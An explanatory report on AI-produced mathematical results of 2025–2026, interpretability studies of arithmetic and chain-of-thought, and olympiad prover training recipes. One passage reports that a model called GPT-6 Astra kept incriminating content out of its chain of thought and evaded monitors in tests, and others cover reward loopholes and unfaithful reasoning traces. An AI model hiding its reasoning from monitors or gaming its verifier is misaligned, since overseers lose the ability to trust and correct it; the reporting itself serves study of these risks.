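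However, OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234 problems, which lowers the rate to 5.9 per cent. It claims special cases for another 27 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives these figures and notes that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45 per cent. At that rate, 4,000 problems would have yielded 1,800 results. The earlier list may have been easier, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse, but 45 per cent was evidently a poor guide to its performance on open problems in general.

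Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, so the release is harder to dismiss than the successes of the spring and summer as a search that happened to find the right mathematical objects.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which is too little for groups of 10,000 agents. If the failed problems cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per result was about 11 times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000, still far less than the millions spent on Navier–Stokes.

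Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these runs. The company published prompts for only ten of the proofs, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT said people should treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until they can replicate them. OpenAI may also have run the same prompt several times and kept the best paper, which would make the 9.3 per cent a pass@k figure with an unknown k.

About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard noted in mid-November that people had still not run the standard tests on many of them. Leech and colleagues did not consider the 14 repairs unusual for new mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 372 is a low rate, but it covers only the first few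 days, and specialists often take months to find errors in hard proofs.

### What was new in three of the October results

One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, no nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/8. Earlier results excluded zeros only from a thin region that narrowed towards the edge of the strip where nontrivial zeros can lie. The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

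The new theorem improves the limit on how far the number of primes up to x can differ from the standard estimate. Its limit is roughly x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis implies one of roughly √x. For x equal to a trillion, these are about 32 billion and one million, and the estimate's actual error is 38,262. There are only about 37.6 billion primes in that range, so the 7/8 bound is almost useless at that size, but it becomes much more informative for very large x.

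The theorem has a Lean proof, which another group has rechecked. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. According to the model's paper, the contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible through a new sieve (a technique for counting primes by discarding other numbers). This connection is new but fairly technical. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, was surprised by the theorem itself. Leech and colleagues quote him as calling it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

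OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. If so, the result is weak evidence about what the model can do from one ordinary prompt.

The second result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The corresponding question for fractions remained open. The obvious way to prove that no such algorithm exists there either was to find a formula of a certain kind that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. With such a formula, an algorithm for fractions would also settle the whole-number case, which is impossible.

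The model produced a claimed proof that there is no algorithm for fractions either, without using such a formula. If the proof is right, it is good evidence that a model can depart from the approach human experts have concentrated on. But the 62-page proof depends on two other new theorems from the same release, both unconfirmed on 10 October, and an error in either would leave a gap in it.

The third group of results concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the Kakeya conjecture, its dimension must equal that of the surrounding space. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. The October release included claimed proofs of the four-dimensional case and of a stronger statement in three dimensions, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. Less than three weeks later,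 OpenAI announced a proof for every dimension.

### The three claims of 26 October

OpenAI announced the general Kakeya proof together with two other results, one of which was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing values for n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions with up to three alternatives each. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Faster algorithms exist, but under the hypothesis the time must still grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0.

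If the hypothesis is false, c can be made as small as one likes. This would overturn an assumption that researchers had long used to argue that certain problems have no fast algorithms. It would not prove that P = NP, because a running time such as 2^√n is not polynomial, even though it is much smaller than 2^(cn) for large n. OpenAI released the model's output for this result and for the Kakeya conjecture.

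The third claim was that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. The prize problem also asks for a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before its release. Until others can read it, the claim is hardly evidence for either view.

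### Navier–Stokes without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down with no outside force. This is stronger than OpenAI's September result, because a force of zero counts as a smooth force. It would also answer the more natural question of whether a fluid can break down through its own motion alone.

The unforced Navier–Stokes result was announced on the same day as the Riemann proof and a readable proof of a breakdown in the unforced Euler equations. Tao ranked the three results by how "digested" they were. According to Torres's summary, Tao put the Euler proof first, the readable but incomplete Navier–Stokes proof second, and the Riemann proof last, because it existed only in Lean. The Navier–Stokes result is less certain than the Riemann hypothesis, since its proof is incomplete, even though its argument is easier to read.

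### The Riemann proof

Alpöge published a four-page note with the code. Its timeline, which Claude compiled, runs from "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to "GRH" (generalised Riemann hypothesis) on 16 November. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several methods. The six weeks followed months of other joint work, and Alpöge wrote that he had been planning for the problem since he was a student.

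He also attempted a written version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). He chose not to publish it because it would have been unreadable.

The approach imitates a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system with q elements. In outline, Stepanov's method works as follows:

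1. Construct a polynomial that has a zero of order m at every solution, so that each of these zeros counts m times.
2. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted in this way. There are therefore at most D/m solutions.
3. In typical cases, this bounds the count with an error of roughly m + q/m, up to a constant. The error is smallest, at about √q, when m is about √q.

The Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems requires an error of that size. The difficulty with the original hypothesis is that ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a zero of order m.

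Alpöge's substitute is a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function attached to one group of symmetries into a function attached to another group. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts.

Published accounts of the note differ on who had which idea. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also says Claude suggested the length. But Maier, in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of the chain itself.

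The difference matters for judging where the new idea came from. Once theta lifts replace the order m, a chain length of √X looks like the natural counterpart of m ≈ √q, so the larger step would be deciding to use theta lifts at all. This is only a guess based on a short description, and making the chain work may have been much harder than choosing its length. Alpöge warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

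He was clearer near the end about who contributed more, saying that Claude "far outpaced" him. He had not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, including higher-rank automorphic forms, so he probably did not supply the details of those parts. Claude could still have assembled those details from existing literature.

### What the checks of the Riemann proof cover

The code fills 175,187 files. Maier reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it and found no comments. The five main theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. They do not cover the much broader families of L-functions that mathematicians often include in the generalised hypothesis.

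The final statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. This reduces the risk that Claude exploited a bug in Lean.

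Volunteers also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. They combined the proof with existing code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, according to Maier, but no checker had rejected the proof.

A second proof announced that day was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it, and about eight hours later he reported that several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. Experts can read the draft, whereas they cannot yet follow the proof of Alpöge's theorem, but so far they can trust only Alpöge's result.

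The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Does the Riemann proof contain new ideas?

The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain "the new ideas in this proof", but they do not say what those ideas are. Tao's first impression was that the argument draws on much of the Langlands programme, a web of conjectured links between number theory and other areas, and on arithmetic geometry. In Torres's summary of Quanta's coverage, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

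Heavy use of existing theory fits the view that AI recombines what people already know. But if Alpöge's description is accurate, using theta lifts in place of Stepanov's high-order zeros could be the kind of new connection that Tao had thought a proof might need. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that had been only partly linked.

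The length of the code is a poor guide to its originality. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was similarly long, although the argument was already known. Much of the Riemann code may likewise be background theory, and Alpöge expects he can simplify the argument enormously. Understanding AI concludes that the code's length, breadth and rough state make it impossible for now to tell whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

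### One prompt or six weeks of guidance

The October papers and the Riemann proof provide different kinds of evidence about scale. A person who types one prompt has little chance to supply a mathematical idea. According to OpenAI, the October model found hundreds of arguments with only a few hours of computing each. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI needs human insight at every important step. But OpenAI's account does not show whether a larger training run or a better method made the model so capable.

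The Riemann theorem is not in doubt, but it is unclear how much of the proof is due to Alpöge and how much to Claude. Alpöge steered the work towards what turned out to be the right setting. A supporter of the new-ideas view can argue that choosing this setting was the decisive insight, and that Claude only carried out a very large calculation within it.

Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis in August without an expert's guidance and failed, but succeeded three months later with an expert guiding it. This suggests that guidance helped, but the later work also lasted much longer and may have used a better model. Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he used.

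More computing may replace some guidance. By Gowers's measure, k bits of hints are equivalent to about 2^k blind attempts. If an average October result needed 1 to 20 million tokens, as estimated, OpenAI's agents used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes, enough to make up for about 13 to 17 bits of missing hints. The calculation is crude, since the agents shared their findings and did not guess blindly. It also holds only if the system can recognise a promising direction.

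None of the three results most central to mathematics, on Navier–Stokes, the 7/8 bound and the Riemann hypothesis, came from the standard single prompt. This would be expected under the scaling view if harder problems simply need more search, but also under the new-ideas view if a single model run mostly reaches combinations of known techniques and people must supply the rest. OpenAI could test these explanations directly by giving the October model the Navier–Stokes problem with one prompt, no human steering and a gradually increasing computing budget.

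## What studies of model internals show about mathematical reasoning

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes between input and output, which prompts, transcripts and costs don't reveal. It could help settle whether a model retrieves stored answers or follows general methods, and whether a stronger model works differently from a weaker one. So far, researchers can explain fairly well how models add two-digit numbers, and can partly explain how they solve problems with a few steps. They know very little about what happens inside a model when it proves a theorem.

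### How researchers find a computation

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which every layer updates. After attention has brought in information from other tokens, a block of artificial neurons, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. To find out how a model adds, for example, researchers proceed roughly as follows:

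1. They run the model on many sums and record the vectors.
2. They look for a pattern that varies with a number in the problem. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the number from the vector.
3. They alter the pattern while the model runs. They can delete it (ablation), strengthen it (steering) or replace it with the pattern from another run (activation patching).
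4. They check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

While a model computes 45 + 30, a researcher can replace the vector for 45 with the vector for 12 from a run on 12 + 30. If the answer changes from 75 to 42, later layers were using that vector as the first number. A probe alone shows only that the vector contains the number, which later layers might not use.

*Circuit Tracing* describes a way to follow many steps of a model's computation at once. The method replaces the model's MLPs with an easier-to-interpret component that imitates them, then graphs how the steps on a given prompt influence one another. Because the graph describes this imitation, researchers still need to confirm it by altering the original model.

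### Addition on a clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one-layer transformers do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The networks turned each number into an angle and added the angles. They could do this with multiplication and addition alone, because of identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

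Other researchers later found that some networks of this kind used a different method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar mechanism in three general-purpose language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. In these models, the vector for a number a contains what they call a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100:

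helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)).

The bracket holds nine numbers, and the matrix C converts them into a vector of the model's own size. A number's place on each circle depends only on its remainder after division by the period, so the circle of period 10 gives the last digit. For 17 + 25, the positions are:

| Period of circle | 17 | 25 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
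| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 17 | 25 | 42 |

The largest circle, in the last row, is enough in principle, but 42 and 43 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle of period 10 and 180 degrees on the smallest. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, suggests that models keep the small circles because the large ones are imprecise.

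Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J, a model from 2021, adds two numbers, a and b. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn that helix into a score for each possible answer.

To test the first part of this account, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 on average. Inserting the model's full vector raised it by 8.34, and a fit that used powers of the number instead of circles raised it by only 3.09. So the helix's nine numbers held most of the information the model needed for addition. On multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, a general statistical summary of the vector had a larger effect than the helix, so models probably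 use some other structure for those tasks.

### Estimates, last digits and rules of thumb

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found parallel paths, including one that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. For 47 + 38, the first path gives an estimate in the 80s and the second gives a last digit of 5, so the sum must be 85. But when asked how it had added two numbers, the model's explanation was the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying. The two paths resemble parts of the helix, since the circle of period 10 gives the last digit and the line and the largest circle give the size.

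An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict this picture. It examined four models, including two versions of Llama 3, on all four basic operations. In the middle and late layers of the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce correct answers. Each tended to respond to a simple pattern. One neuron, for instance, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. On 226 − 68, several unrelated neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to rules of this type. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

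The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 2 can be described as a rule of thumb or as a detector for one position on the circle of period 10. Goodfire found evidence for this in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the neurons that do addition are grouped by circle. Each group computes the sum's remainder when divided by its circle's period, and the groups together produce the sum.

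Some disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular representations as only part of a more complex mechanism, and about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. The clock may explain addition well, while multiplication and division may depend more on separate rules, which would fit the helix's weaker results on those tasks.

Goodfire also found that Llama uses the same neurons for dates. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts that to February. When the researchers changed the output of this addition module, the month in the answer changed too. But they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and they call their account incomplete.

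An arithmetic mechanism that a model reuses for different tasks is evidence against the claim that language models only store answers. Nobody designed the mechanism, so ordinary training can evidently produce general mechanisms, as the scaling view requires. Performance may also depend on how a model organises its work. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models good at arithmetic divide the task among their parts in a way that weak ones do not. But adding two numbers takes a very short, fixed series of steps, and a model could do it perfectly without being able to find a proof.

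### Calculations with several steps

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of what Claude models compute before they write a word. The researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the model's vectors that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. Researchers can compare any vector with these directions to get a list of words that the model is disposed to use, many of which never appear in the output.

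When Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, 21 reached the top of this list about 70 per cent of the way through the layers. The intermediate result 42 followed somewhat later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the calculation depended on the layers at those depths. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

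The lens also lets researchers change an intermediate step. For example, a model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must first identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

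Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a workspace, a small store of concepts that many parts of the model can use. The workspace holds roughly 25 word directions at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the vectors. When they deleted its strongest contents across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

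These experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model just looks up answers. Their relevance to research is limited, though, because the basic lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Many mathematical concepts, such as "class field tower", take several tokens, and the researchers have only begun to extend the method to these. Swapping number words also worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens does not match how the model represents them. Outsiders can try the method on open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* did with a small example.

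Searching for a solution is harder than following a fixed series of steps. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model (3 million parameters) on an arithmetic puzzle that requires search and backtracking. Using linear probes on the model's vectors, they could predict better than chance whether its reasoning was on the right track. But shifting the vectors in the directions they had found did not consistently improve the model's reasoning.

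This is relevant to Gowers's observation that language models lack a "nose" for promising approaches. A model may contain information about whether an approach is working but fail to use it when choosing what to do next. If so, training the model to use that information could help, without requiring a new kind of AI. The result comes from one very small model, so it is only weak evidence about large ones.

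### What the written reasoning can show

On longer problems, a model does much of its calculation in the text it writes before its answer, called its chain of thought. This text can be essential to the answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that if someone replaces a model's finished written chain with filler, the model can do no better than the best circuit of fixed depth, whatever its training, because its layers limit how many sequential steps it can take. One test case is a version of the task with five cups, in which each move is one of 60 rearrangements. For long lists of moves, such a circuit can only guess, with one chance in 60 of being right. Small transformers that had learned to write out each intermediate arrangement solved lists of every length tested, but did no better than chance when the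 researchers erased the chain.

He and colleagues then tested open reasoning models on AIME and on MATH-500, a set of contest problems. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The models could evidently still find the answer in disordered sentences because they had already done the sequential work while writing them. This could happen even if the sentences were false or unreadable.

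In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's written steps justify its answers. They used computer-generated word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on correct solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems. On problems with 23 operations, it got 58 per cent of the answers right, but 31.6 per cent of those correct answers, or about 18 per cent of all answers, came with invalid written solutions.

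More than half of these faulty solutions had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, a step might add the number of animals instead of the number of glands and still give the right total because both happen to be 21.

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled a tenth of the tokens in the training solutions. The resulting model got 60 per cent of the hardest problems right, about the same as before, but never wrote a valid solution. They also trained a model on problems paired with solutions to other problems. It still got 82 per cent of problems of familiar length right, mainly the short ones, but on longer problems it did little better than a program that always answers zero. Apparently, models need little help from the chain on short problems but need relevant content on longer ones, even if that content is too garbled to count as a derivation.

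Puduppully and colleagues measured whether the written steps were valid, not whether they matched the model's internal computation. A model can compute correctly but write the steps down badly. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether the written steps match the computation. Some experiments found that models often bypass their written reasons when they produce an answer, while others found that models compute mathematical answers step by step through the text.

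This affects how much weight to give Arul Shankar's reading of the chain of thought behind the unit distance counterexample. The counterexample is correct however the model found it, but the passage about high degree may have either prompted the discovery or recorded something the model had already computed.

Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. None of these tests involved mathematics, where a model normally has no reason to conceal its steps.

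A change of design could have a more direct effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. This lets the model do more sequential computation without writing out the steps. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

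### From olympiad problems to research proofs

Some researchers have begun to use model internals to study olympiad problems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a competition in which contestants are given a problem, a model that has solved it and a type of change to the problem, and predict whether the model would also solve the changed versions. Mathematicians write each problem as a template, so that a program can, for example, change the three side lengths of a triangle and recalculate the answer. The organisers report that such variants can systematically mislead even strong models, including GPT-5.2, so some olympiad-level success in that generation was brittle.

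Early attempts to tell reliable contest solutions from lucky ones by examining a model's internals did only slightly better than chance. With an open model of 8 billion parameters, a linear probe predicted robustness correctly 58 per cent of the time (plus or minus 7.5 points), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69 per cent (plus or minus 10). If this distinction is so hard to detect, researchers are a long way from recognising a new mathematical idea inside a model.

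No published study appears to have examined a model's internals while it found a research proof. The transcript behind the zeta-zeros result records what a subagent wrote and did, but not its activations. Such a study would also be harder than the arithmetic studies, which look at only a few tokens. OpenAI's agents produced billions of tokens on Navier–Stokes, and researchers would first have to find the few where the decisive idea appeared.

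If someone did find such a moment, they would have to compare models to tell which view it supported. The scaling view would gain support if smaller models of the same design also had the mechanism behind the idea, and if it became stronger or more reliable with size and further training. Deleting the mechanism should then also make the large model worse at other hard problems. The new-ideas view would gain support if the mechanism appeared only after a laboratory changed the architecture or training method, and if much larger models of the older type still lacked it. It would be hard to show that a model lacks the mechanism, because a lens or probe can miss one that represents information in an unexpected way.

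Researchers would need a different test to determine whether the idea was new to mathematics. Data attribution estimates which training texts influenced a particular output. If the decisive step depended mainly on a paper that contained the same argument, the model probably retrieved it. If the step drew on separate papers from areas that nobody had connected, that would be evidence of a new connection, but not of whether scale or a new method enabled the model to find it. Studying the model's internals would require its parameters and earlier versions for comparison, while data attribution would require its training data.

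## What laboratories disclose and what outsiders can infer

Outsiders do not have the parameters or training data of the models behind the proofs of 2026, so they cannot repeat the training with one component left out. But they can study systems whose developers published their training methods, compare what the leading laboratories have said about their own models, and use rough estimates of how much AI progress comes from computing power.

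### Two published olympiad recipes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually checks a final answer, but many proofs have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then judge them to be valid. Their solution was to train a language model to mark proofs, and to use its marks as the reward:

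1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. They trained an existing DeepSeek model as a verifier. Its reward for each proof was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's mark and s′ is the verifier's.
3. This reward had a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right low mark while inventing the errors. A second model, the "meta-verifier", therefore learned to check whether the reported errors were real. By its own assessment, the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
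4. A proof-writing model then learned to write a proof and assess it. The proof's mark made up 76 per cent of its reward and the accuracy of the assessment 24 per cent.
5. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples to learn from. The researchers ran it many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the errors it found. In the last two rounds of training, this replaced human markers entirely.

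The reward in step 4 is 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model presents it as perfect, but 0.24 if the model honestly lists its flaws. The model can therefore learn to recognise failure even from problems it never solves, though it does not learn from them how to find the proof.

The finished system also used a lot of test-time compute. On the hardest problems, it first generated 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then produced 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds. One problem could therefore involve more than 8,000 proofs and, if each got 64 reviews, over half a million reviews.

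ByteDance's system writes its proofs in Lean, so it does not need a trained verifier. In *Seed-Prover*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the model a reward of 1 when Lean accepted a proof and 0 otherwise. They left out problems that the model already proved more than a quarter of the time, and generated easier variants of those that were too hard. The model writes lemmas before it attempts the main theorem, and Lean checks each lemma separately, so the system can combine lemmas from different attempts. In the setting that uses the most compute, it starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it has a few thousand proven facts, and it uses a few hundred of them in the final attempt.

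Seed-Prover reached its gold-level score only after the olympiad's deadline. By the deadline it had solved four of the six problems, for 28 points, and gold required 35. It finished a fifth proof afterwards. Human experts had also translated the problems into Lean.

The table sorts the main ingredients of both systems relative to what developers knew by mid-2025. Some of the labels are debatable.

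| Ingredient | System | Scale or new method? |
|---|---|---|
| Large pre-trained language model | Both | Known method |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic reward | Both | Known method |
| Easier variants of hard problems | Seed-Prover | Known method, used in AlphaProof |
| Many attempts, with revision | Both | Mostly more computing |
| Geometry engine trained on 230 million generated problems | Seed-Prover | Faster and larger version of a known design |
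| Shared pool of lemmas and conjectures | Seed-Prover | New way to organise the search, so engineering |
| Trained verifier for written proofs | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Old idea (a learned reward) in a new use |
| Meta-verifier and reward for honest self-assessment | DeepSeekMath-V2 | New method, but a modest one |

Neither recipe has a radically new design. A third published system at this level, described in *Aristotle* (2025), used a different approach, in which a model that reasons in prose guides a step-by-step search for a Lean proof. According to the paper, the lead on Lean benchmarks had alternated for two years between systems that build a proof step by step and systems that write it whole.

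Different designs reached a similar level within a few months, which suggests that none of their special components was essential. They share a large language model, reinforcement learning and heavy use of test-time compute. Their results are good evidence that known methods and modest improvements were enough for olympiad gold, but much weaker evidence about research, because both designs depend on a large supply of contest problems.

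### What the leading laboratories say about their models

A core team of three built OpenAI's olympiad model, with a final push of about two months. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, team member Noam Brown recalled that his colleague Alexander Wei had proposed a "new technique" and that others at the company were sceptical. Wei said that early results showed progress on tasks whose answers are hard to verify, whereas earlier reinforcement learning had focused on answers that a program could check. The team also let the model think for longer and ran several agents in parallel. Brown said they probably could not go into much detail about the techniques.

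Other OpenAI staff stressed how ordinary the model was. Jerry Tworek said it had received "very little IMO-specific work" and that OpenAI had only continued training its general-purpose models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Willison quoted Bubeck calling it a "next-word prediction machine" and Brown saying it included "new experimental general-purpose techniques". These two remarks are compatible, because Bubeck was describing how the model writes and Brown was describing how OpenAI had improved it.

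According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI similarly described the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture as a general-purpose reasoner, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem. This matches advice Brown gave before o1 appeared, when a Stanford mathematician proposed working together on hard problems. Brown answered that improving general reasoning was the most promising route. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reported that the olympiad model still could not solve the mathematician's test problem, but that its answer now acknowledged this.

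Google DeepMind used a more specialised model for the 2025 olympiad. *Aristotle* describes it as an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. International Business Times reported that Alpöge used an internal version of Anthropic's Claude for the Riemann proof. Public accounts describe how he steered the work, but not how Anthropic trained the model. On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times noted that the company had not commented publicly on the claim.

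If OpenAI's description of its model as general-purpose is accurate, AI does not need a design specific to mathematics to do research-level work. But a general-purpose model can still depend on a new idea. Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, for example, was both new and general-purpose when OpenAI introduced it. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the description about whether scale or an advance in method produced the results.

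### What is missing

After the olympiad result, Gary Marcus asked how the architecture of OpenAI's model differed from that of earlier models, how much each problem had cost to solve, and whether OpenAI had trained the model on raw or preprocessed data. OpenAI did not answer at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI has since released more about how its models solved particular problems, but little about how it built them.

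| Announcement | What OpenAI disclosed | What it did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | The proofs and the general approach | The new technique, architecture, data and cost per problem |
| Ten results, August 2026 | Lean proofs, the cost of the tokens and a narration of the model's thinking | The number of failed attempts and the original reasoning |
| 372 problems, October 2026 | The papers, the number of problems tried, average compute, and ten prompts with summaries of the reasoning | The model's name, the other prompts and the compute for each problem |

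None of these disclosures includes the amount of computing that went into training, which is the figure most relevant to the scaling view.

Some of the published details also reveal less than they seem to. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. This seems to be the total for all ten, though Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each. Either way, it excludes the cost of failed attempts, and Brown said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. The model wrote the narrations afterwards from reasoning that OpenAI has not published, so they are not original records.

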